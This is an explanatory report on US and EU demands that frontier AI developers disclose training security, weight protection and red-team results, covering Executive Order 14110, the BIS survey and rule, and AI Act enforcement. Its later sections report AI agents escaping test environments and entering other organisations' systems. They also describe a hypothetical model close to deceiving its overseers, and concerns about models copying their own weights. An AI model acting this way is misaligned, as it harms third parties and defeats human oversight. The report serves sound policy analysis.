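# Government information requests to frontier AI developers about training security, model weights and red-team results

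## What governments ask frontier AI developers to disclose

Since 2023, governments have questioned frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, about how they secure those models and what their safety tests turn up. A US executive order put the questions in their plainest form. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed the text that appeared as the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). In section 4.2(a)(i) he directed the Secretary of Commerce to require three things of the companies concerned:

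1. An account of any training under way or planned, and of the physical and digital protections "taken to assure the integrity of that training process against sophisticated threats".
2. A statement of who owns the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and who possesses them, together with the physical and digital measures that protect them.
3. The model's results in red-team tests, in which testers play the attacker, and a description of what the company did to meet its safety objectives.

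Companies had to supply this on an ongoing basis. The duty also applied to companies that had only shown an intent to build such a model, so officials could have learned of some models before anyone had trained them. For the third question, Biden assigned the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to write guidance on red-teaming. Until that guidance existed, companies had to include their results on whether a model could do four things: make it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons; find software flaws and write the code that exploits them; use software to influence real or virtual events; and copy or spread itself. The clause covered any such tests a company had conducted, but did not itself require companies to conduct them.

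The order applied to "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Because no one can tell in advance whether a model will meet that definition, Biden added a provisional threshold of more than 10^26 computing operations in training, or more than 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would take between eleven and twelve days to reach 10^26 operations.

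### Training runs, weights and red-teaming

A model starts as a very large set of numbers with more or less arbitrary values. In a training run, software feeds the model data, measures how far its output is from the desired output, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that carried out this part of Biden's order, defined a training run broadly in a proposed rule published in the Federal Register (2024), as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. This includes later rounds, known as fine-tuning, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide further changes. The broad definition matters for the first question because a saboteur can try to corrupt a model in a late round as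 well as in the first and largest one. Training integrity is the assurance that nobody has secretly altered the data, the code or the model during training.

Model weights are the numbers that training produces. They determine how the model responds to what a user types, and they hold nearly everything the developer paid for. They are also portable. A model with 50 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 100 gigabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. The largest models need more space, but still only ordinary storage hardware. One company may own the weights while another holds them, for instance when a developer's model runs in another company's data centre, so there is good reason to ask about both ownership and possession.

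Once someone steals a copy of the weights, the developer cannot recall it, and may not notice the theft because the original stays in place. The thief can run the copy on hardware the developer does not control, beyond the reach of account bans and usage monitoring, and can retrain it to remove the refusals the developer built in. If the developer later finds and fixes a dangerous flaw, the fix changes only the developer's own copies. Technical safeguards therefore protect the public only while the developer controls the weights, which helps explain why Biden's definition counts a model as dual-use even if the company offers it to users with safeguards against the unsafe capabilities.

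Some developers publish their model weights. Once the weights are released, theft no longer matters, and a developer asked who possesses them can only answer that anyone who downloaded them does. Questions about training and testing still matter, arguably more than before, because the developer cannot withdraw the model if the answers reveal a problem.

Biden's order defines red-teaming as organised testing that looks for weak points in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developer taking part. A tester might pose as someone planning a poisoning and try to persuade the model to answer questions it would normally refuse, or give it access to a practice network and see whether it breaks in. Red-team results therefore cover both what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold, and readers have to distinguish between the two.

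### Why governments ask

BIS gave its reasons in its 2024 proposal, and they reflected the law it relied on. The Defense Production Act lets the president collect information from industry to judge whether it can supply the national defence. BIS therefore began with how industry uses AI. Makers of aircraft, missile launchers, satellites and security software already build AI into their products, and BIS expected them to need dual-use foundation models to remain competitive. An agency that depends on such a product needs to know whether an enemy could disable or manipulate the model inside it, and whether the model behaves unpredictably where an error could kill people. BIS also wanted to count the companies with the plans or the hardware to build these models, so that the government could decide whether to stimulate their development to secure a supply.

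BIS also wanted enough information to tell whether adequate safeguards protected the models from foreign adversaries or non-state actors who might steal or misuse them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) treats the theft of a powerful model's weights by a foreign actor as one of three scenarios for which the US government should prepare. It warns that a leak or theft could significantly undermine the government's ability to respond, so it calls for protections to be in place before sufficiently capable systems exist. Asking developers about their protections helps prevent theft only if someone acts on a poor answer in time.

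Most of the literature presents disclosure as a potential source of early warning. Developers see a new capability before the public does, often by months, and a government that hears of it can prepare. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a report about new cyber or biological capabilities, after which government security experts could propose further tests or new rules. Wasil and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer whose own tests show that a model is close to deceiving its overseers and can find holes in the software that contains it. Some employees are worried but do not know whom in government to contact. The paper presents this planning scenario as plausible rather than certain, and it illustrates how evidence of a danger can sit inside a company when nobody outside has a routine way to see it.

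The European Commission requests information as the enforcer of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) that the aim is for AI to be developed, released and used safely and transparently in Europe. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, she said competition had become so fierce that companies might put insufficiently tested products on the market, and that some developers had already failed to control their own services.

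The European Commission asks about many of the same subjects as the Biden administration did. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, its safety questions of August 2026 concerned the protection of models against physical, human and AI-related risks, evaluation by outside experts, and monitoring once a model is on the market. BIS presented itself mainly as representing a future user that wanted to know what it could rely on, whereas the Commission wants to know whether a company is obeying the law. The consequences of answering therefore differ, and The Star notes that the Commission's requests are a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

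### Confidential answers, publications and incident reports

A developer can answer a government's questions in confidence, publish information for everyone, or report an incident. These have different readers and triggers, and doing one does not satisfy an obligation to do another, though people tend to conflate them in public debate.

A confidential answer goes to a limited number of officials. BIS promised to treat everything it received as business confidential under the Defense Production Act, which forbids disclosure unless the president determines that withholding the information would be contrary to the national defence. On those terms, a company can describe unreleased models and particular weaknesses. It will say much less in a system card, the document that developers commonly publish alongside a new model, because competitors and attackers can read it as well as customers and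 researchers. A government can also publish the answers it receives. Kolt and colleagues point out that the UK government requested details of several leading companies' safety practices and then published them. A developer that knows its answers will be published writes them for the public from the start.

Kolt and colleagues propose that developers share information about current and upcoming training runs only with governments. Red-team results, evidence of dangerous capabilities and descriptions of security standards would also go to independent experts and to other participating developers, but a developer would receive this information only if it contributed its own. Kolt and colleagues admit that the line between what to share with other developers and what to withhold is hard to draw, because a technique for making a model behave well is both a safety measure that others could usefully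 copy and a trade secret about how to build a good model.

Under the AI Act, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic must report serious safety incidents to the AI Office without being asked. In the summer of 2026, both companies disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Virkkunen confirmed in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had filed reports, but said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission then asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices since.

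She told the Portuguese journalists that the gaps exist because the companies themselves sometimes seem unaware of what their agents are doing. Governments can use information requests to learn what a developer knows and has kept to itself, but they will not get early warning of problems the developer has not noticed.

### Chronology

- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with the three questions.
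- **26 January 2024:** BIS issues a mandatory survey to companies that it believes are developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models.
- **11 September 2024:** BIS publishes its proposal for quarterly reports on the same subjects.
- **January 2025:** President Donald Trump revokes Biden's order; the AI order that follows appears in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January.
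- **June 2026:** Trump signs an order after which, according to NAM's *Trump Signs AI Model Executive Order*, companies could begin giving the administration access to powerful models a month before release.
- **2 August 2026:** The AI Office begins to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports.
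- **Late August 2026:** The Commission uses these powers for the first time and demands information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Virkkunen confirms in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.
- **6 November 2026:** The Commission sends OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents, on Virkkunen's account; unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* put an approach to both companies in October.

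### The trouble with a useful answer

A developer could answer all three of Biden's questions briefly by saying that it restricts access to its systems, encrypts its weights and tests its models before release. Almost any company could say the same, so the answer would be of little use to officials. To judge the protections, they would need to know where the copies of the weights are, how many people can access them and which simulated attacks succeeded. To judge the red-team results, they would need to know what the testers tried and how the model responded. But a thief who obtained these details would know where to start, and someone intent on misuse would know which tricks work.

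BIS acknowledged that the information it meant to collect was "extremely sensitive" and invited public comment on how to gather and store it. Direct access to a model raises similar security concerns. When OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model in May 2026, a journalist asked how the Commission would keep unauthorized people from gaining that access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission's spokesman promised the necessary precautions but gave no specifics. Kolt and colleagues list the capacity to protect highly sensitive information first among the things a government recipient needs, ahead of technical competence, and expect governments to need significant time and talent to build it.

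## The 2024 US survey and the proposed quarterly reports

The administration used section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to oblige companies to answer Biden's three questions. This section lets the president gather information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", demand reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony where he thinks this necessary or appropriate to administer the act. It expressly covers studies of industry's capacity for defence. According to BIS's proposal in the Federal Register, an earlier executive order had delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS.

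BIS normally uses this power to survey one industry at a time about its staff, suppliers, finances and research. Bullock (2024) notes in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* that such a survey has typically produced a single long assessment and that BIS had already surveyed the AI industry once, in 1994.

Section 705 belongs to Title VII of the act, which covers information. To compel companies to do more than answer questions, a president has to use Title I. BIS could therefore use section 705 to ask what a company was training and how it protected the resulting model, but not to forbid the training or order better protection. Lawfare, a legal publication, drew this distinction between the two titles when Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, was threatening to use the act against Anthropic, and called a move to Title I an enormous escalation.

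### The survey of January 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, said in a Wired report reproduced by the Stanford Emerging Technology Review that companies would have to tell the department "every time" they trained a new large language model and give it the safety data for review. She told Reuters that companies would have 30 days to respond, and said, "Any company that doesn't want to comply is a red flag for me" (Shepardson, 2024). BIS sent out a single questionnaire, although "every time" had suggested a standing duty. By September, BIS was calling it a "pilot survey" in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

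Little is public about who received the survey or what they wrote. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reported in September 2024 that the U.S. Department of Commerce had collected initial responses from major AI developers and providers of computing power. The department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), published a month later, adds that companies had reported their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and the large computing clusters they owned. Neither the department nor the law firm named any respondents or gave the number of responses. The department also did not list the protection of model weights among the topics covered, although Biden's order required BIS to ask about it, so outsiders cannot tell how fully companies answered that question.

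The trade associations that commented on the later rule give some clues to the questionnaire. One was the Software & Information Industry Association, which represents nearly 400 companies. In SIIA's *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), it asked BIS to revise several parts of the survey:

- BIS collected scores on a set of benchmarks, the standard tests of general performance. SIIA considered these imperfect proxies that companies could game, and expected the field to move on to others.
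- SIIA wanted less attention to whether a company would "pause" development or deployment, and more to whether it had put the right safeguards in place.
- It wanted the questions about outside evaluators to reflect their actual role. Evaluators contribute to a company's risk assessment, SIIA wrote, but are not usually in a position to decide whether a model is fit for release.

SIIA also asked that developers be allowed to explain their answers in prose, because they build some safeguards into the product around a model rather than the model itself. If SIIA's comments describe the 2024 questionnaire accurately, BIS asked for much more than a list of training runs, including how companies decide whether to proceed. However, this is an inference from a lobby group's objections, not from the questionnaire itself.

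### The proposed rule, followed through one training run

The survey was conducted once, but on 11 September 2024 BIS proposed asking the questions every quarter. Any "covered U.S. person" would have to report a training run of more than 10^26 operations, whether under way or planned within six months. They would also have to report acquiring a large enough computing cluster. The term included US companies and their foreign branches, US citizens and permanent residents, and anyone located in the United States. BIS left models trained mainly on biological data for a separate survey.

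Take a developer that plans a model with 500 billion active parameters, meaning the weights that the model uses for any one piece of text, and wants to train it on 40 trillion tokens, the word fragments into which software cuts its training data. For each token, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out the corrections costs about twice as much again. That makes roughly six operations per parameter per token:

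6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

The run exceeds the threshold by a fifth. With 33 trillion tokens, it would use 9.9 × 10^25 operations, and the developer would not have to give notice of it. BIS specified that a multiplication combined with an addition counts as two operations. A developer that counted it as one would get 6 × 10^25 for the original run and conclude that the rule did not apply.

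If the developer intends to start training on 1 September, it must list the run in the notice due on 15 April, which covers everything planned up to 15 October. The table shows BIS's proposed deadlines alongside one possible course of events.

| Step | Deadline in the proposed rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer notifies BIS by email | 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January | 15 April |
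| BIS sends questions | None | 22 April |
| Developer answers | 30 calendar days | 22 May |
| BIS tells the developer that an answer is incomplete | None | 1 June |
| Developer resubmits | 14 calendar days, repeated until complete | 15 June |
| BIS asks for clarification | None | 22 June |
| Developer clarifies | 7 calendar days, or longer if BIS agrees | 29 June |

The developer's deadlines add up to 51 days. BIS set no deadlines for itself, so the exchange could take considerably longer. In this example, BIS receives the last clarification two months before training starts, early enough to ask about weak protections while the developer can still change them. The model doesn't exist yet, so its red-team results would have to come in later quarters.

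The developer would report the run again on 15 July and 15 October, and also on 15 January if the run ended in November. If the developer then started nothing else above the threshold, it would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters. The seventh confirmation would be due on 15 October of the following year, 21 months after the last notice of activity. The duty would then lapse until the developer had something new to report.

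The proposal is unclear about what those seven confirmations mean. The explanatory section has companies affirm that nothing in their last report has changed, while the rule text has them affirm only that they have no "applicable activities", meaning no new training run or cluster above the threshold. A developer that finished training in November and found a dangerous capability in March would have to report it under the first wording, but under the second it could probably just email a confirmation that it had no applicable activities. Since testing often continues after training ends, BIS would have needed to settle this in a final rule.

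The schedule also allows late decisions to go unreported for months. If the developer decided on 16 April to begin on 1 May, its next notice would not be due until 15 July. A cluster running at 40 per cent of a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second would finish the run in about 35 days, in early June. BIS would learn of the model after training had finished and might not get answers to its questions until mid-August. Few companies put together a project of that size within two weeks, but they do change the size of planned runs, and a modest increase can put a run over the threshold.

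Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, saw the same weakness and asked BIS to require notice within five days of any major capability improvement with imminent implications for national defence. It also wanted developers to forecast when such capabilities would emerge and to provide a short summary that non-experts could read.

The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) warned clients that a company failing to notify BIS might be compelled to produce the information, criminally prosecuted, or both.

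### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

BIS accepted comments on the proposal until 11 October 2024, under docket number BIS-2024-0047. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, raised the broadest objection, which was to the rule's legal basis, and asked BIS to withdraw the rule. In a statement accompanying its comment, the group called the Defense Production Act an emergency power and argued that AI was not an emergency (Americans for Prosperity Foundation, 2024). It objected in particular that the reports would continue indefinitely.

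Republicans in Congress had made a similar case. At a budget hearing in June 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte told Raimondo that Congress meant the act for securing munitions in wartime, and that the country was not at war. According to Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), she replied with other examples of the act's use, such as semiconductors. The foundation considered this an evasion, but her answer was at least relevant, since the dispute is partly about whether governments have confined the act to weapons.

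Bullock shows that presidents of both parties have used the Defense Production Act for non-military purposes, including to supply California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001. Congress has also widened the act's definition of national defence to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Bullock argues that section 705 does not limit the Bureau of Industry and Security to one-off surveys. He considers the objections reasonable on policy grounds but legally weak. He acknowledges that similar unease dates back to at least 1992, when President George H.W. Bush signed a renewal of the act but complained that collecting industrial data under section 705 in peacetime would intrude on the people who own and work in American businesses.

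BIS's argument that weapons makers will need frontier models to remain competitive has some support in the act itself, in which Congress links the international competitiveness of US industry to its ability to support the national defence. This reasoning supports questions about reliability and theft quite well, but it gives less support to some of the questions commenters wanted BIS to add. Mozilla (2024), the organisation behind the Firefox browser, suggested asking about training data and red-team results on bias, out of concern for transparency and AI's effects on society. Adding such questions would have strengthened the objection that BIS was misusing a defence law.

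The rule's text gives less support to the foundation's complaint that the government was seeking "excessive control over AI development". The rule would not have required developers to run tests or wait for permission. But it would have let BIS ask about matters beyond the listed topics, and collecting information can make later control easier. In *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty*, Egan, Simon and colleagues advised clients of the law firm Skadden that BIS might use the reports to shape export controls on models. OpenAI evidently saw a risk here. According to Bullock's summary of its comment, OpenAI asked BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security, and to use it solely to ensure that safe, reliable and effective AI remains available.

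No court decided whether the rule was lawful. Bullock expected that only a developer covered by the rule could realistically sue, and found none that objected to mandatory reporting in principle. Anthropic asked for half-yearly rather than quarterly reports, more time to answer, changes to some definitions and secure handling of the answers. The developers had already promised to share similar information voluntarily, which may explain why they did not object. Their lack of objection made a lawsuit less likely, but it does not show that the rule was lawful.

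The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the rule but also urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly. Explicit authorisation would have answered the legal objection. It would also have made the reports harder to abolish, because repealing a statute requires Congress, whereas a president acting alone can revoke an executive order.

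### Who would have to report

BIS expected the rule to apply to between zero and 15 companies, all of them well-resourced technology firms. The rule was aimed mainly at the next generation of models. BIS said the threshold exceeded the computation used to train all or virtually all models then in use, so zero was a serious possibility.

Critics doubted that computation was the right measure. In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that some very large models would pose little danger, while some smaller ones performed better and posed more. It wanted thresholds based on performance, which BIS would adjust as models improved, and noted that NIST's AI Safety Institute, also part of the Commerce Department, had recommended judging risk by capability.

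The criticism is right about finished models, but BIS wanted notice up to six months before training, when there is no performance to measure. Developers can estimate computation at that stage because they must budget for it in advance. The Center for AI Policy defended the computation trigger as an interim measure that BIS should keep revising. A performance test could usefully have brought in smaller models after training, but if it had replaced the trigger, BIS would have lost its advance notice.

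Even supporters of a numerical threshold found this one hard to apply. SIIA asked for a consistent way to measure computation, preferably the principles agreed by members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and so did another trade association, CCIA, in its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024). CCIA also considered the definition of a training run unclear and wanted a list of activities that did not count as one. BIS had defined training to include fine-tuning without explaining whether a developer should add the computation from each round together. If the example developer spent 9 × 10^25 operations on the first round and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, it could count them as two runs below the threshold or one run above it.

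Mozilla asked when a company counts as having "planned" a training run. A start-up may have an idea on paper but no money to carry it out, and founders could honestly disagree about whether to report it. Mozilla wanted BIS to define the term, and to review the thresholds at least every six months so that ordinary developers would not fall under the rule as computing became cheaper.

Open-source projects raised a different problem, because it may be unclear who has to report. Mozilla gave the example of an American who contributes to a large project in her free time, without knowing who started it or having any say in its plans. If the project passes the threshold, it is unclear what she has to report to BIS. The Center for Data Innovation added that such projects may have no clear owner of the weights. BIS answered that only rich companies can afford runs of this size. That probably resolves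 most cases, but it leaves open whether a volunteer is responsible when a rich company pays for the run.

### The cost of quarterly reports

BIS estimated that the survey would take all respondents together 5,000 hours a year. Commenters divided this by 15 companies to get about 333 hours each, or about 83 hours a quarter. This is the lowest average that fits BIS's estimate, since the same total would come to 1,000 hours each if only five companies were covered. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, wrongly treated 333 hours as the most that BIS expected of any company.

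The associations still considered the estimate too low. CCIA wrote that it "vastly underestimates" the work. The Chamber said a report would require time from the people who run the computing infrastructure, build and red-team the models, and forecast customers' demand for computing, as well as from their lawyers. This is plausible, but none of the three associations offered its own estimate, so it is unclear how far off they thought BIS was. The Center for AI Policy replied that the cost was minimal compared with the cost of training such models. Even 1,000 hours is about half a working year for one employee.

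SIIA and CCIA asked for half-yearly or annual reports, and the Chamber for annual ones. CCIA also wanted 60 days, instead of 30, to answer follow-up questions. Under BIS's proposed schedule, companies would file a notice every three months covering the next six, so most planned runs would appear in two notices before they began. With half-yearly notices, they would have appeared in only one. Annual notices would have left half of each year uncovered unless BIS also extended the six-month period that each notice covered.

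BIS could more easily have agreed to reduce repeat reporting. CCIA proposed that a company that had already described a model or cluster, and had nothing new to add, should only have to confirm that it was still in operation. The Chamber likewise asked whether companies had to report the same cluster every quarter. BIS had already promised a simple notification for companies with no changes, so the two sides were close, and a clearer text could have settled the point. CCIA also argued that BIS would have to read all the answers it demanded soon enough for them to be useful, a concern the agency should have shared.

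### After the revocation

Bullock expected BIS to adopt an amended version of the rule soon unless the next administration changed course, which the Trump administration did. The rule was still a proposal when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and BIS appears to have neither finalised nor formally withdrawn it since. The survey appears to have had no second round. The government's data from it describes companies as they were in early 2024.

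Trump's revocation removed the instruction to collect the information but left section 705 in place. Lawfare noted that Congress had most recently extended the Defense Production Act through September 2026, so the survey can be revived under section 705 only if the act is still in force. In Lawfare's view, Biden's use of the act set a precedent that makes it harder for developers to argue that the act has nothing to do with AI, but they can still contest particular demands. Another Lawfare article, published in May 2026, listed the act among a few possible legal bases for a president to require developers to submit models for vetting.

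Trump chose a voluntary arrangement instead. His June 2026 order invites companies to give national security agencies early access to the models most capable in cybersecurity. It gives the government no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In late July, officials had still not settled the review process, the definition of a frontier model or whether the scheme was truly voluntary, according to Hess's *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (2026). The government may learn more about a finished model from early access than from a written report, but early access comes too late to reveal a planned training run and does not show who holds copies of the model's weights.

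BIS has meanwhile returned to regulating hardware. Its rule of 16 November 2026 aims mainly to stop companies in China and other restricted countries from renting large amounts of US computing power abroad (see the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). It requires US-headquartered recipients of advanced chips in five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, to report monthly. These reports serve export control and do not replace the questions BIS put to developers in 2024.

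The closest thing to a new federal duty on developers came in October 2026 from the Super Intelligence Force, a White House working group. It declared that reporting and fixing security incidents was a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays Anadolu and Axios. The reports described no way to monitor compliance and no penalty for refusing. The statement applies to incidents that have already happened, and as of December 2026 no federal rule appears to have replaced the proposed duty to tell BIS about a large training run before it starts.

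## The European Commission's requests for information

The US proposal never took effect, but the European Commission can already compel answers under the AI Act. It may question any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is headquartered. Developers of models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, have the heaviest duties. The Act presumes that this category includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold BIS proposed.

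### The duties behind the questions

The Commission's questions must relate to duties the Act already places on developers. The European Commission's *Article 53*, a page of its online edition of the Act, lists the basic ones. A developer must keep up-to-date technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and give this to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must also tell businesses that build on the model what the model can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers that release a model and its weights under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

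Article 55 adds four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using it. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* also lists a duty to notify the Commission of such a model.

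These duties closely match Biden's questions about protecting the weights and about red-team results, but they match his question about training integrity less closely. A developer has to document its training process, and protecting a model against attack could reasonably include protecting it from sabotage during training, but neither article mentions sabotage.

### From a request to a fine

Under Article 91, the Commission may demand the documentation required by Articles 53 and 55, or any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must specify the information required, set a deadline, and state its legal basis, its purpose and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The article sets no standard deadline. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the request is sent. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts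 can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work. A developer's lawyers may supply the answers, but the developer remains fully responsible for them.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The 7 per cent maximum that The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* mentions is for other breaches of the Act, such as prohibited uses of AI.

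The maximum fine is the same whether a developer neglects its safety duties, ignores a request or gives a wrong answer. This is unusually strict even within the Act. For companies that make AI systems rather than general-purpose models, Mondaq puts the maximum for misleading an authority at €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover. The Commission still has to weigh the gravity and duration of each breach, so the fine for a late reply would presumably be much smaller than the fine for leaving a model unprotected.

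The Commission can fine a developer for giving a wrong or incomplete answer through negligence as well as on purpose, so a company that underreports its incidents because it never looked for more could be liable. But whether an answer is incomplete depends on what the Commission asked. It would struggle to fine a developer for giving a general answer to a general question, whereas it can fine one for giving a wrong number if it asked for a number.

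It is less clear how soon the Commission could fine a developer that doesn't respond. According to Euractiv, the Commission sends a second request if the first goes unanswered, and can impose a fine only after that. But Article 101 mentions no second request and allows fines for failing to comply with any Article 91 request. Mondaq describes a similar two-step procedure for AI systems, in which the AI Office can send a simple request, which recipients don't have to answer, or a binding one. The Commission may intend to be as lenient with model developers, but Article 101 does not require it to be.

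If the written answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a developer to correct its documentation on the basis of written answers alone, but it can demand better safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, to restrict sales of the model or have it withdrawn or recalled, the article requires only that the step be necessary and appropriate. A court would probably not accept weaker evidence for a recall than for a demand for better safeguards, so in practice an evaluation is likely to come first in both cases.

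A developer can avoid such a demand by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission may then make those commitments binding and close the matter. The Commission can also fine a developer for breaching its duties without evaluating the model. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its response. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

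### The report that Code signatories file

Developers can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU document of July 2025. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign, so it must show the Commission that it complies with the Act in another adequate way.

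Under the safety and security chapter, a signatory files a Safety and Security Model Report with the AI Office by the time it puts a model with systemic risk on the market. The report describes the model, the risks the signatory identified, the tests it ran and their results, and the measures it took to keep the model safe and secure. The signatory must also justify the release by explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would change that judgement. The filing includes any reports from outside evaluators. The signatory has to update the Model Report if later events undermine its reasoning.

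The AI Office thus receives many of the answers without asking. However, a company can train a model, test it and use it in-house for months before it must send the AI Office a Model Report. The Code's separate commitment on serious incidents partly covers this period. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, signatories commit to tracking, documenting, reporting and correcting such incidents throughout a model's life, including before its release.

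### The requests of August 2026

The Commission sent its first requests under Article 91 in late August 2026. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, a Saturday, but Euractiv had reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week, so a date of 26 August or earlier is more credible.

Commissioner Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know above all how developers prevent humans or AI from stealing a model. The question covers cybersecurity and the protection of buildings and equipment. Biden's order had not mentioned theft by AI. Virkkunen's wording could cover an attacker who uses AI to break in, or a model that copies its own weights out of the company. She described the subject more broadly to the Act's scientific panel on 9 October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions include whether developers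 run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

The Commission also asked how much access developers give to outside evaluators and what they do with outside safety recommendations. The level of access matters because an evaluator who can only use the finished product may miss capabilities that its safeguards conceal. Virkkunen told ECO that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, but the Act is less definite. Article 55 requires adversarial testing, and an annex on documentation allows that testing to be internal or external. The Code commits its signatories more firmly to using outside evaluators, so the Commission could hold a signatory to outside testing more easily than it could Meta.

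Its remaining questions concerned how developers monitor a model's use once the public has access. In the remarks these outlets report, Virkkunen did not mention sabotage of training or who holds copies of the weights. The questionnaires may cover more than she described.

At about the same time, the Commission sent separate copyright requests to more than 30 companies. According to Euractiv, these companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not responded to informal enquiries about copyright. The safety requests went to fewer companies, only some of the developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen said the Commission had not contacted every developer because it had been in close dialogue with some of them for months.

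Some later reports combined the two sets. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* counts "over 30 requests" on subjects from copyright to cybersecurity and safety, which gives the impression that the Commission questioned 30 developers about the security of their models. Combining the sets also makes it hard to tell who received which questions. On 9 October, Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests. dpa links the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic with the summer's hacking incidents, but the Chinese companies may have received safety questions, copyright questions or both.

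### The summer's incidents and the November questions

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. ECO reports that there were more than 700 agents. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) reports that Google acknowledged on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a test. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, Virkkunen also mentioned incidents at Meta and at independent model evaluators.

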